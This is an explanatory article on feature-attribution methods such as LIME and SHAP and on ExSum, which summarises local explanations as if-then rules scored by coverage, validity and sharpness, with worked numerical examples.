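# Rules that summarise how a model treats its input features

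## Feature attributions and the step from one case to a general claim

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each feature of the input a number for its contribution. Features are the parts of an input, such as the words of a text, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. These explanations are local because each concerns a single input, whereas a global explanation describes the behaviour of the model as a whole. An explanation summary builds a global explanation from local ones using a set of if-then rules, each giving the numbers to expect for certain features across many inputs. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) develops this idea in the most detail.

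One of their examples is a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For one review, a method called SHAP assigns about 0.48 to the word "memorable" and about -0.02 to the word "for". Each number is an **attribution value** (many papers say "saliency"), and a method that computes such values is an **explainer**. A positive value means that the word moved the model's output towards the class being explained, here "positive", and a negative value means that it moved the output away from that class. In this review, "memorable" moved the output strongly towards "positive", while "for" had almost no effect.

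The sign of an attribution value describes how a feature affected the score at its present value, but people easily read more into it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people without machine-learning training the attribution values for an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. Four of them thought the sign and size of a value showed how the score would move if the applicant changed that feature. Attribution values do not contain this information. For example, a feature can lower the score at its present value, and raising that feature can lower the score further.

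### How LIME and SHAP compute the values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box and experiments on it. To explain one review, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with randomly chosen words missing and runs the model on every copy. It gives each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. It then fits a linear equation *g* to the model's outputs *f*, choosing coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

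$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where *z* is a copy, *z'* is the list of words present in it and π is the weight. A cap on the number of words keeps the equation short; in their simulated experiments the cap was 10 words and the number of copies 15,000. The coefficient of a word is its attribution value. The fit only has to hold near the original review, and it can fail even there if the model's behaviour is far from linear.

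SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. For every subset *S* of the other features, SHAP compares the model's expected output when *S* and the feature in question are known with the expected output when only *S* is known. The attribution value is a weighted average of these differences:

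$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\big],$$

where *F* is the set of all *M* features and *f<sub>x</sub>(S)* is the expected output given the features in *S*. The weights amount to revealing the features one at a time and averaging over every possible order. Together with a base value, which is the expected output when no feature is known, the attribution values add up exactly to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Twenty words already have more than a million subsets, so in practice software approximates the sum. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, is a linear fit of the kind LIME uses, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

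The two-word review "not good" illustrates the arithmetic, with invented numbers. Suppose the expected probability of "positive" is 0.5 when neither word is known, 0.9 when only "good" is known, 0.4 when only "not" is known and 0.1 when both are. Adding "good" first raises the probability by 0.4, and adding it after "not" lowers it by 0.3. Its attribution value is the average, 0.05, which is close to zero even though "good" is usually a positive word. For "not", the two differences are -0.1 and -0.8, which average to -0.45. The two attribution values sum to -0.4, the change from 0.5 to 0.1.

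An attribution value depends on the explainer as well as on the model and the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP can fill in an absent feature from typical data regardless of the rest of the input, or only with values that are likely given the known features. The two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Whether an attribution value is faithful to the model's computation is a separate question.

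Comparing values across many inputs also requires a common scale. Zhou and colleagues multiply all the values by one factor so that they lie between -1 and 1, which preserves their signs and proportions. If each review had its own factor, the strongest word in every review would score 1 or -1, and a review full of forceful words would look the same as one in which no word had much effect. A minor drawback is that scaled SHAP values add up to a fixed multiple of the change in the prediction, rather than to the change itself.

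### Why one explanation cannot carry a general claim

A reader who sees values of 0.48 for "memorable" and -0.02 for "for" may conclude that positive words get high values and stop words (very common words such as "for" or "the") get values near zero. Zewe (2022) describes the same kind of generalisation in *Unpacking black-box models*, an account of the ExSum work. People see an explainer highlight "memorable", "flawless" or "charming" and assume that all positive words contribute positively, which according to Zhou might not always be the case.

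The review supports this statement no more than its rivals. "Memorable" is a positive word, but it is also an adjective, fairly long, fairly rare, and at a particular place in a particular sentence. Its value of 0.48 is just as consistent with "adjectives get high values" or "rare words get high values". The review also does not show what value "memorable" would get after "not" or "hardly".

User studies suggest that readers still generalise from single cases to the whole model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave non-technical participants a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted default risk and SHAP values for its features. The study included 40 supervised participants and 107 online crowd workers. Participants formed a view of the whole model from these cases, and became less confident in it after the researchers tested them on it.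 All nine participants interviewed by Xuan and colleagues applied trends from one applicant to others. They saw a different kind of explanation, a curve showing how one person's score changes as one feature varies, but they made the same error. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this error is among users in general.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what the prediction alone reveals. They take all the models of some class that make the same prediction for an input, then keep only those that also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the first, by a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. SHAP values for a single input are not informative in this sense when the model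 may be any decision tree, but they are when the tree is known to be shallow. The result covers tabular data and applies to a reader who assumes nothing else about the model, so it does not make every attribution value worthless. One remedy they suggest is to give explanations for a whole region around the input instead of a single point.

Zhou and colleagues draw an analogy with measuring a classifier's accuracy. Nobody would call a classifier accurate because it got one review right. Normally, an evaluator records whether each prediction in a test set was correct and averages the results into an accuracy figure. For more detail, the evaluator draws up a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model assigned each possible label to reviews of each true class. The evaluator interprets the results only after these steps, concluding, for instance, that the model is too generous to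 lukewarm reviews.

When people read explanations, they tend to interpret one attribution value ("the model likes positive words") and then extend the interpretation to every other input. Zhou and colleagues propose to generalise the measured quantities first and interpret them afterwards. A word's attribution value is a measured quantity that an explainer can compute again for other reviews. "The model likes positive words" is too vague to test because it does not specify which words count as positive, how high a value has to be, or how many exceptions are tolerable. A statement about the values themselves has to specify these things before anyone can check it, and the "memorable" rule can be scored only after such a check.

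### Where general claims are needed

The most familiar use is the search for spurious cues, which are features that go together with the right answer in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the same subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained after they removed many such words scored lower on the original posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). One odd explanation is enough to raise suspicion, but deciding whether to clean the data and retrain requires knowing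 how far the model depends on the cue.

In the same paper, a few explanations worked very well in one case. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. It was an easy case, with one flaw that the researchers had planted themselves, and they had confirmed on 60 further photographs that the classifier relied on snow. Someone with an unfamiliar model has to do that check alone. *GLARE* (2026), which presents an interface for querying large collections of explanations, gives whether a model relies on snow as a typical user question, and notes that current tools leave people to filter and combine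 local explanations by hand to answer it.

The need for general claims is even clearer in fairness checks. Zewe gives the example of a researcher who suspects that a model discriminates by gender and writes two rules, that male pronouns contribute positively and that female pronouns contribute negatively. Discrimination would be a pattern across many reviews. A negative value for "she" in a single review proves little, since it may depend more on the surrounding words than on the pronoun.

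Some researchers also hope to learn about the world from a model. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* describes a cancer model that outperforms clinicians. The model might be faulty, or it might have picked up an early sign of disease in X-rays that doctors do not know about or had thought irrelevant. The article calls this line of research very young. A possible sign of disease matters only if it recurs across patients, so the pixels highlighted in one X-ray are at best a starting point.

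### Choosing a few varied cases

LIME's authors had already seen that one explanation is too few, and their answer was to choose several with care. Their procedure, **submodular pick**, starts from a budget *B*, the number of explanations a person is willing to look at. It arranges the explanations of all available inputs in a table *W*, with a row for each input, a column for each feature and the absolute attribution value in each cell. The importance of feature *j* is the square root of its column total, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so a feature that matters in many inputs ranks high. The procedure then looks for the set *V* of at most *B* inputs with the greatest coverage,

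$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some input in } V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j,$$

which is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation. (Coverage has another meaning when applied to rules.) An exact solution is computationally hard to find, so the procedure adds one input at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. The coverage function is submodular, which means that an input adds less the more inputs are already in the set, and for such functions this greedy method reaches at least 1 - 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. In the authors' toy table of five documents and five words, the second and fifth documents together show every word but one. The third would be a wasted choice after the second, because the user has already seen its words.

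Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on the two newsgroup classifiers. Crowd workers saw both classifiers' explanations for six documents, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They chose correctly much more often when submodular pick had selected the documents than when the documents were random. In simulations with pairs of random forests, submodular pick's advantage over random selection was largest when the simulated user saw only a few explanations.

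This is good evidence that a varied sample helps people to choose between two models, but users still have to form any general claim themselves from the cases shown. The coverage formula treats a feature as covered once it has appeared in a single chosen explanation. If "memorable" has a value of 0.48 in one chosen review and a negative value in another, its appearance in the second adds nothing to the coverage score, and the change of sign is lost because the table holds absolute values. Users can therefore easily miss the exceptions that would correct a hasty generalisation.

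Zhou and colleagues ask the user to write down the generalisation and then test it on the whole dataset. The rule can be short. For example, Zewe reports a rule for the film-review classifier that negation words, such as "not", "no" and "nothing", have negative attribution values.

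## Conditions that say when a rule applies

The rule that negation words have negative attribution values applies only to negation words, so a program testing it must decide whether the rule covers each word in each review. The yes-or-no test for this is the **applicability condition**, and writing one takes more choices than the rule's short wording suggests.

### The explained unit

The word "good" has no attribution value of its own. Only an occurrence of "good" in a particular review has one. *ExSum* therefore applies conditions to an **explained unit**, which is one feature in its context:

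$$u = (x, y, l), \qquad 1 \le l \le L_x.$$

Here *x* is the whole input, *y* is the corresponding output, *l* is the position of the feature and *L<sub>x</sub>* is the number of features in the input. Zhou and colleagues call each unit a "fundamental explanation unit". The sentence "They felt like the same movie to me." contains nine units, counting the full stop, and the unit for "same" has *l* = 5. Another review containing "same" supplies another unit, with its own attribution value.

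The condition is a function *a*, the applicability function, which takes a unit and returns 1 if the rule covers it and 0 otherwise. The share of units that a rule covers also depends on how much each unit counts. Zhou's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, gives every input the same total weight and divides it equally among the input's features, so long reviews do not dominate the result. Each unit in the nine-word sentence therefore carries a ninth of the sentence's weight, and a word in a three-word review counts three times as much.

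The unit does not include its own attribution value. If a condition could depend on that value, an author could limit a rule to words whose values already lay in the predicted range, and the rule would be correct by construction. The mathematical definition prevents this, but the framework's software does not. According to the *ExSum Package Documentation*, the condition and the predicted range are both Python functions that receive the same unit object. That object has to give access to attribution values because a predicted range may depend on the values of other words in the review, so authors must make sure their conditions do not use attribution values.

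### Kinds of condition

Most conditions depend only on the feature itself. For the rule suggested by "memorable", the function is

$$a(u) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,s(x_l) > 0.638\,\big],$$

where *s*(*x<sub>l</sub>*) is the sentiment score of the word at position *l*, and 0.638 is the score of "memorable". The film-review dataset supplies these scores. "Flawless" and "charming" pass the test, while "memorable", if one reads the inequality strictly, does not. The threshold is a parameter, so the author can move it without rewriting the function.

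Other conditions on the feature use a word list or a grammatical label. The negation condition in *ExSum* covers a short list of words, including "not" and "n't", and any word that a parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) labels as a negation. "Hardly" meets the condition only if the parser gives it that label. Zhou and colleagues define stop words by eight parts of speech, including pronouns and punctuation marks, so "she" and a comma satisfy the same condition. An author who wants rules about male and female pronouns has to remove those pronouns from the stop-word class first.

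A condition can also test the feature's position. The test *l* = 1 covers the first word of every input, whatever that word is. A test on the whole input, such as a length of at least *L* words, covers either every word of the input or none. An author can join it to another test with "and", for example to cover only the positive words in long sentences.

Conditions on the output pick out units by what the model predicts. A rule may apply only where the model predicts "positive", or only where the model is unsure:

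$$\max_c\, m(x)_c \le 0.6,$$

where *m*(*x*)<sub>*c*</sub> is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. With two classes, this selects the reviews to which the model gives a probability of "positive" between 0.4 and 0.6.

The last kind of condition concerns relations between features. Zhou and colleagues needed it for their other model, which decides whether two questions have the same meaning. They call a word a matching word if it is a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or pronoun and occurs exactly once in the other question, ignoring capitalisation. One pair in their data is "Is there a reason why we should travel alone?" and "What are some reasons to travel alone?" Here "travel" is a matching word, but "reason" is not, because the other question has "reasons", even though most readers would pair the two. A word that occurs twice in the other question also fails the condition,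 because the rule compares a word's attribution value with that of a single partner.

Relational conditions can be much more elaborate. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for when internal signals of GPT-2 small, a small language model, become active. Their conditions have a similar form, although the rules do not concern attribution values. In one illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely as the next word, but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes it less likely. Some conditions depend on which of two patterns occurs more often.

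Friedman and colleagues point out that people do not easily discover cancelling words and counts by inspecting the texts that activate a signal most. Someone who collects words with high attribution values and writes a condition from what they have in common runs the same risk. The collection leaves out occurrences whose values a nearby "not" has lowered, so the person writing the condition has no reason to add "unless 'not' comes before it".

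### Descriptors

The program receives a review as a string of words, without information such as whether "memorable" is positive or "the" is a stop word. A condition that refers to such properties needs **descriptors**, which are values computed in advance for each word. Zhou and colleagues also call descriptors "features". The *ExSum Package Documentation* leaves the choice of descriptors to the user, who supplies a list of values of any type for each word.

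For the film-review model, Zhou and colleagues used five descriptors. For "same" in "They felt like the same movie to me." they have these values:

| Descriptor | Value for "same" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | 0.028 | close to neutral |
| Part of speech | ADJ | adjective |
| Named entity | O | not part of a name |
| Dependency tag | amod | modifies a noun, here "movie" |
| Word frequency | 0.000714 | about 7 in every 10,000 words |

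"Same" therefore fails the test for strongly positive words, and it is neither a stop word nor part of a person's name. It would meet a condition for adjectives or one for words with a sentiment score near zero. From this description, a rule author would probably expect an attribution value near zero, but SHAP gives it -0.82 on a scale from -1 to 1. In this sentence "same" expresses the complaint that the films were alike, which none of the five descriptors captures. The word would have the same five values in "by the same director", where it expresses no complaint.

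The descriptors have to suit the task. For the question pairs, Zhou and colleagues dropped the sentiment score, which has little bearing on whether two questions are equivalent. They added a descriptor that records whether each word is in question 1 or question 2, because a word's match cannot be found without it. For a model that answers questions, they suggest recording the kind of question word, such as "what" or "when". Choosing descriptors takes knowledge of the subject and is one reason writing rules by hand is slow.

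Errors in the descriptors also carry over into the rules. If a parser labels a verb as a noun, a condition on nouns will cover it, and the model's treatment of the verb will look like an exception to the rule.

### Conditions on the output and what they cannot do

For the question pairs, Zhou and colleagues also split most of their rules by the predicted class. Matching words have one rule for pairs predicted to be equivalent and another for pairs predicted to be different. The attribution values varied more in the pairs predicted to be equivalent, so a single rule would have had to use one range for two rather different groups.

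When a rule is split by the model's prediction, a person with a new pair of questions can see that "travel" is a matching word but cannot tell which of the two rules applies until the model has classified the pair. Rules of this kind therefore describe attribution values only once the prediction is known and cannot forecast them from the text alone. Getting the prediction takes little computing time, since the model has to run only once. The limitation matters more to someone who wants to anticipate how the model will handle a new type of input, because the prediction is what they are trying to work out.

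A condition on the model's prediction can also make a rule true by arithmetic alone. Unscaled SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the base value, so if the base value is 0.5, the values in any review with a predicted probability above 0.5 must sum to more than zero. A rule that words in such reviews have positive values on average would therefore hold whatever the model had learned. LIME's coefficients, which Zhou and colleagues used for the question pairs, do not obey this sum exactly, so the constraint is looser there. The arithmetic also constrains only the total, so their finding about the spread of the values does not follow from it.

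The software stores the true label separately from the prediction. Combining conditions on both can isolate the model's mistakes, for instance by selecting only words from negative reviews that the model classifies as positive. This is useful for diagnosis, but a condition on the true label works only on labelled data, so nobody can apply it to a new review without already knowing the right answer.

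### Intervals in tabular data

Explained units carry over to tables unchanged. The input *x* is a row, such as one patient or one day, and *l* is the number of a column. Columns already have fixed meanings, so many conditions can use them without a parser. For a numerical column, the natural condition is an interval. Zhou sketches a medical rule of this form, in which a patient's blood pressure has a high impact on the model's mortality prediction if it is above 160/100.

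A feature's effect on the prediction can differ greatly between intervals of its values. *fmeffects* (2023), which presents a software package for R, reports how a model's predicted number of daily bicycle hires changes when the temperature rises by 5 °C. On days at or below about 16 °C the prediction rises by 728 hires on average, and on warmer days it falls by 196. A single average over all days would hide this change of sign. Both numbers are changes in the prediction, not attribution values, but a rule about attribution values could equally well use the conditions "temperature at most 16 °C" and "temperature above 16 °C".

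A condition that only restricts a feature's own value to an interval is often not enough. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) plots SHAP values for a model of bicycle hire and finds that the same feature value can have different SHAP values. This happens because features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. The hour of the day, for example, interacts strongly with whether the day is a working day. A condition that tests only for eight in the morning would cover both working days and Sundays, so it needs a second test for whether the day is a working day.

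These conditions define a **region**, a part of the input space where the model treats a feature in a similar way. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), a package that looks for regions, stores them as readable rules such as "workingday = no". In the paper's example, a neural network predicts two peaks in bike hire on working days, at commuting times, and one leisure peak on other days.

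### What a missing descriptor costs

A condition cannot separate two uses of a word if the descriptors do not distinguish them. For example, "good" has the same sentiment score with or without "not" before it. A rule for positive words therefore covers both uses, and its author must either widen the predicted range or accept many exceptions. Once someone notices the problem, the author can add a descriptor that checks the preceding words for a negation, since the unit contains the whole input.

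*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) measures the effect of leaving a useful feature out of the conditions, again on bicycle hire. It uses a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and a statistical test for interactions, which identified only the hour and the working day. An analyst relying on the test would have built conditions from these two columns and left out temperature, which seemed relevant on practical grounds. Allowing temperature into the conditions reduced the remaining variation in the effect of the hour by a further 15%.

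In that case temperature was at least a column in the table, so it was easy to try. Text has no such list of candidate descriptors. A poor score also doesn't show that a descriptor is missing, because an explainer with erratic values could produce the same result. *ExSum* gives another possible cause, that one number per word cannot represent what several words do together. If so, no condition on single words would make the values easy to predict.

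### Broad and narrow conditions

Once the descriptors are chosen, the rule writer still has to decide how finely to divide the units. One option is a separate condition for each distinct word, which needs no descriptors and lets the rules closely follow each word's observed values. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 30 reviews and got more than 500 rules, which fitted those reviews better than they fitted new ones. A similar procedure for the question pairs produced more than 2,000. Such rules do not cover words absent from the sample or show what "gorgeous" and "best" have in common. They also do not separate different uses of a word, so "same" as a complaint and "same" as a neutral adjective share a rule. Dividing further, down to one rule per unit, would reproduce the list of local explanations that the summary was meant to replace.

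Broad classes have the opposite fault. "Negative words" is easy to understand, but it mixes adjectives with nouns and verbs, and strong words with mild ones. Zhou and colleagues gave strongly negative adjectives their own rule because their values were easier to predict than those of other strongly negative words. They did not do the same for positive adjectives, where they saw no such advantage. It is sensible to start with a class that a person would recognise and divide it only if the parts behave differently.

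Gkolemis and colleagues measure how much of the variance in a model's predictions on tabular data a summary reproduces. A summary with one curve per column reproduces 70.3%. Dividing the hour curve by working day, temperature and year adds 18.7 percentage points, and dividing the temperature curve adds another 1.1. Dividing the working-day curve would add 5.5 points on its own, but it adds nothing once the hour curve is divided, because both divisions describe the same interaction. The package rejects any division that adds less than one point beyond those already accepted.

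Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) found similar diminishing returns in *GRANITE*. They divided the bicycle data into regions to reduce the disagreement that arises between two measures of a feature's effect because they treat interactions differently. For one model, two regions left 30% of the original disagreement, up to four left 12%, and up to eight left 4%. But bicycle hire suits this approach, because the daily pattern changes abruptly between working days and other days. Herbinger and colleagues note that smoothly varying effects may require many regions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

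Some behaviour may have no short description. Most of the internal signals that Friedman and colleagues studied took around 100 word-pair patterns to describe well. Signals in the model's later layers tended to need more patterns, and the descriptions still fit them less well. A rule limited to ten readable conditions may therefore miss much of the detail.

Counting rules is also an unreliable way to judge how simple a summary is. The stop-word rule for film reviews has one condition, but Zhou and colleagues let its predicted range vary by word. For the question pairs, they divided stop words by part of speech within a single rule. To predict the value of "the", a reader needs these finer divisions as well as the rule's name.

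Letting a rule's predicted range vary can also be better than adding conditions. If attribution values rise gradually with sentiment, a threshold at 0.638 separates words scoring 0.63 and 0.65, even though the model treats them almost alike. More thresholds would make the jumps between predicted ranges smaller but require more rules. A single rule whose predicted range rises with the sentiment score would avoid the jumps.

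## The range a rule predicts and how the rule is scored

The "if" part of a rule, the applicability condition, picks out the units that the rule covers. The "then" part gives the attribution values to expect for those units. It can take several forms, such as a range that rises with a word's sentiment score. Anyone with the explainer's output can check how often the expectation was right and how much it ruled out.

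### The behaviour function

*ExSum* calls the "then" part the **behaviour function**, *b*. It takes a unit that the rule covers, together with the attribution values of all the other features in the same input, and returns a set of attribution values, the **behaviour range**. A rule is the pair of functions *r* = ⟨*a*, *b*⟩. If *e*(*u*) is the value that the explainer gives to unit *u*, the rule is right about that unit when

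$$e(u) \in b(u),$$

where *b*(*u*) is shorthand that leaves out the other attribution values. The unit's own value is not among the inputs. A function that could see it could return exactly that value and never be wrong.

Most behaviour functions are constant and return the same interval for every unit. The value of "memorable" in the film review was 0.479 before rounding, so a reader who generalises from it expects

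$$b(u) = [0.479,\ 1]$$

for every word with a sentiment score above 0.638. The upper limit is 1 because scaled attribution values cannot exceed it.

The range can also depend on the unit's descriptors. To make it rise with the sentiment score, an author might write

$$b(u) = [\,0.5\,s(x_l) - 0.2,\ \ 0.5\,s(x_l) + 0.2\,],$$

with invented coefficients. A word with a sentiment score of 0.63 then has a range of 0.115 to 0.515, and a word with a score of 0.65 has a range of 0.125 to 0.525.

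A range does not have to be a single interval. The *ExSum Package Documentation* gives the example of a feature that always has an extreme value, in either direction:

$$b(u) = [-1,\ -0.9] \cup [0.9,\ 1].$$

Two separate intervals might suit a word such as "very" if it strengthened praise in good reviews and criticism in bad ones. A single interval would have to run from -1 to 1 to include both groups of values, so it would exclude nothing. The software treats all intervals as closed, so someone writing a rule who wants to exclude an endpoint moves it by a tiny amount, such as 0.00001.

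### Ranges relative to other attribution values

Some patterns concern the order of the attribution values in an input more than their size. Suppose someone suspects that the model gives the first word of a review more weight than any other word. The condition is *l* = 1, and the range starts just above the highest value among the remaining words:

$$b(u) = \big(\max_{l' \ge 2} e^{(l')},\ 1\,\big].$$

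The review containing "memorable" begins with the word "As". The highest value in that review is 0.48, for "memorable", so the rule wrongly predicts a value above 0.48 for "As". The lower limit would be different in another review. *ExSum* gives a similar form for a feature whose value exceeds that of every verb in the sentence. Anyone using that form has to decide what the rule predicts for a sentence without verbs, which has no highest verb value to exceed.

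The question-pair model called for a comparison with one particular word. "Travel", for example, is a matching word in the two questions about travelling alone, and it seems reasonable that the model should treat its two occurrences alike. A rule for matching words can therefore predict a value within a margin *δ* of the partner's value *e'*:

$$b(u) = [\,e' - \delta,\ \ e' + \delta\,].$$

If the margin is 0.1 and one "travel" has a value of 0.30, the rule predicts a value between 0.20 and 0.40 for the other. The rule doesn't predict whether matching words have high or low values. The first "travel" is within 0.1 of the second exactly when the second is within 0.1 of the first, so when the rule covers both words, its predictions for them are either both right or both wrong.

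Relative ranges need the explainer's output for the other features. LIME and SHAP compute the values for a whole input in one run, so the actual value for "travel" is usually available by the time its range can be worked out. A relative rule therefore describes a regularity in existing explanations. Someone who has read only the two questions cannot use it to predict a value, but they can use a constant range if the rule's condition does not depend on the model's prediction.

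Access to the other values also makes empty rules possible, as the definitions imply. Since the unscaled SHAP values of an input have a fixed total, a behaviour function could subtract all the other values from it and return what is left:

$$b(u) = \Big\{\, f(x) - \phi_0 - \sum_{l' \ne l} \phi_{l'} \Big\},$$

where *f*(*x*) is the prediction, *φ*<sub>0</sub> the base value and *φ*<sub>*l'*</sub> the SHAP value of feature *l'*. With exact SHAP values this rule would apply to every feature of every input, would never be wrong, and would predict a single number each time. It would get full marks on all three of the scores defined below, for any model whatever. Nobody would write such a rule by accident, but a reader of a relative rule should check how much of its success comes from the explainer's arithmetic.

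### Coverage and validity

**Coverage** is the share of units to which the rule applies:

$$\kappa(r) = \mathbb{E}_{U \sim P_U}\big[a(U)\big].$$

Under Zhou's weighting, the distribution *P<sub>U</sub>* draws an input first and then one of its features. Take a sentence of two words and a sentence of eight, with one positive word in each. A rule for positive words covers half of the short sentence and an eighth of the long one, so its coverage is

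$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} = 31.25\%.$$

A plain count would give two words out of ten, or 20%. The difference matters when comparing a rule's coverage with ordinary word frequencies, because a type of word that is common in short reviews has a higher coverage than its frequency in the corpus.

**Validity** is the share of covered units whose attribution value lies in the behaviour range:

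$$\nu(r) = \mathbb{E}_{U \sim P_a}\big[\mathbb{1}\{e(U) \in b(U)\}\big].$$

Here *P<sub>a</sub>* is *P<sub>U</sub>* restricted to the units that the rule covers, which keep their relative weights. If the rule is correct for the positive word in the two-word sentence but wrong for the one in the eight-word sentence, its validity is 80% rather than 50%, because the word in the shorter sentence has four times the weight.

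Other research on rules uses similar terms for different quantities. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) presents a method that turns attribution values for time-series classifiers into rules about the series. It defines coverage as the share of whole test series that satisfy a rule, and confidence as the share of those series that the model assigns to the class named in the rule. An ExSum rule can cover a single word in a review. Its validity concerns the values the explainer assigns, not the model's classes, so a validity of 90% does not mean that the rule predicts the model's output 90% of the time.

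Validity counts any value outside the predicted range as a miss, no matter how far outside it is. If the range is 0.479 to 1, values of 0.47 and -0.9 count equally as misses. Validity is also a single average, so it doesn't show where the misses occur. One rule for positive words could score 90% by being right everywhere except after "not", while another could score 90% with misses scattered at random. The misses would reveal a missing condition in the first rule, but probably not in the second.

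All the scores are averages over a dataset, so they have sampling error. A rule with a coverage of 1.6% applies to about 80 words in a sample of 5,000. If the words were independent and had equal weight, a measured validity of 90% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The true standard error is probably larger, because words from the same review share a context and a few common words may account for many of the 80 cases.

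### Sharpness

A rule can always raise its validity by widening its range, and a range of -1 to 1 is right about everything. **Sharpness** measures what the range excludes:

$$\sigma(r) = \mathbb{E}_{U \sim P_a}\big[\,1 - P_E\big(b(U) \setminus \{e(U)\}\big)\,\big].$$

*P<sub>E</sub>* is the distribution of attribution values over all units, covered or not. Ignoring the removal of *e*(*U*), sharpness is one minus the probability that an attribution value drawn at random from the whole dataset would fall in the range. If a range has a sharpness of 90%, a random value would fall in it 10% of the time. If the range varies from unit to unit, the formula averages these probabilities over the covered units.

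Measuring the size of a range by probability rather than length takes account of how unevenly attribution values are distributed. The interval from 0.479 to 1 takes up about 26% of the scale from -1 to 1, but only 0.2% of the words in the film reviews have values that high. A range of the same length around zero would contain far more words and would be much less informative about any of them. Probability is also unaffected by a change of scale, so doubling every attribution value and the limits of the range leaves the sharpness the same. Zhou and colleagues allow for replacing *P<sub>E</sub>* with another measure suited to a particular application, although sharpness might then lose its simple meaning as a probability.

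They estimate *P<sub>E</sub>* with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on the scale at each observed attribution value and adds the bumps together to form a continuous curve. The area under the curve between two limits is the estimated probability that a value falls between them. According to the *ExSum Package Documentation*, the software takes a weight for each value, so that short and long reviews can count equally here too. It then stores the cumulative distribution, the probability of a value at or below each point, as many short straight segments. The software can find the probability of an interval with one subtraction, and can add the results for a range made of several intervals. Estimating the curve is slow on a large dataset, so users compute it once in advance.

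The formula removes the unit's own value, *e*(*U*), from the range before measuring it, because some values are extremely common. LIME's cap on the number of words is one cause. If every review has 40 words and the cap is 10, at least 30 words in each review have a value of exactly zero. Suppose zero accounts for 75% of all values, and a rule predicts that stop words have a value of exactly zero. No range could be narrower than a single number, yet without the removal its sharpness would be only 25%. With the removal, each stop word that does have a value of zero contributes 100%, because nothing remains in the range once zero is taken out. A stop word with some other value still contributes 25%. At a validity of 90%, the rule's sharpness is

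$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 92.5\%.$$

With this removal, a precise prediction no longer scores lower just because the predicted value is common. However, the same rule would get perfect scores if an explainer returned zero for every feature.

Removing one value matters only if that value has a nonzero probability, which no single value has when *P<sub>E</sub>* is a smooth curve. The exception is usually the value 0, and the software has a setting for it called `zero_discrete`.

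### A worked case with ten values

A small example shows how the three scores behave together. Suppose the dataset contains ten units of equal weight with these attribution values:

-0.6, -0.3, -0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8

Suppose a rule covers four of ten units and predicts that their values lie in the range from 0.2 to 1. Its coverage is 40%. The four values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Three of them are in the range, so the rule's validity is 75%.

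For sharpness, treat each of the ten values as having a probability of 10%, without smoothing. The range contains three of the ten, so a random value falls in it 30% of the time, and sharpness before the removal is 70%. With the removal, the calculation goes unit by unit. The unit with the value 0.1 lies outside the range, so there is nothing to remove and it contributes 70%. For the unit with the value 0.2, taking 0.2 out of the range leaves two of the ten values in it, and the unit contributes 80%. The units at 0.5 and 0.8 also contribute 80% each. The average is

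$$\frac{0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8}{4} = 77.5\%.$$

Moving the lower limit gives other results for the same four units:

| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness before removal | Sharpness after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 75% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |
| -1 to 1 | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

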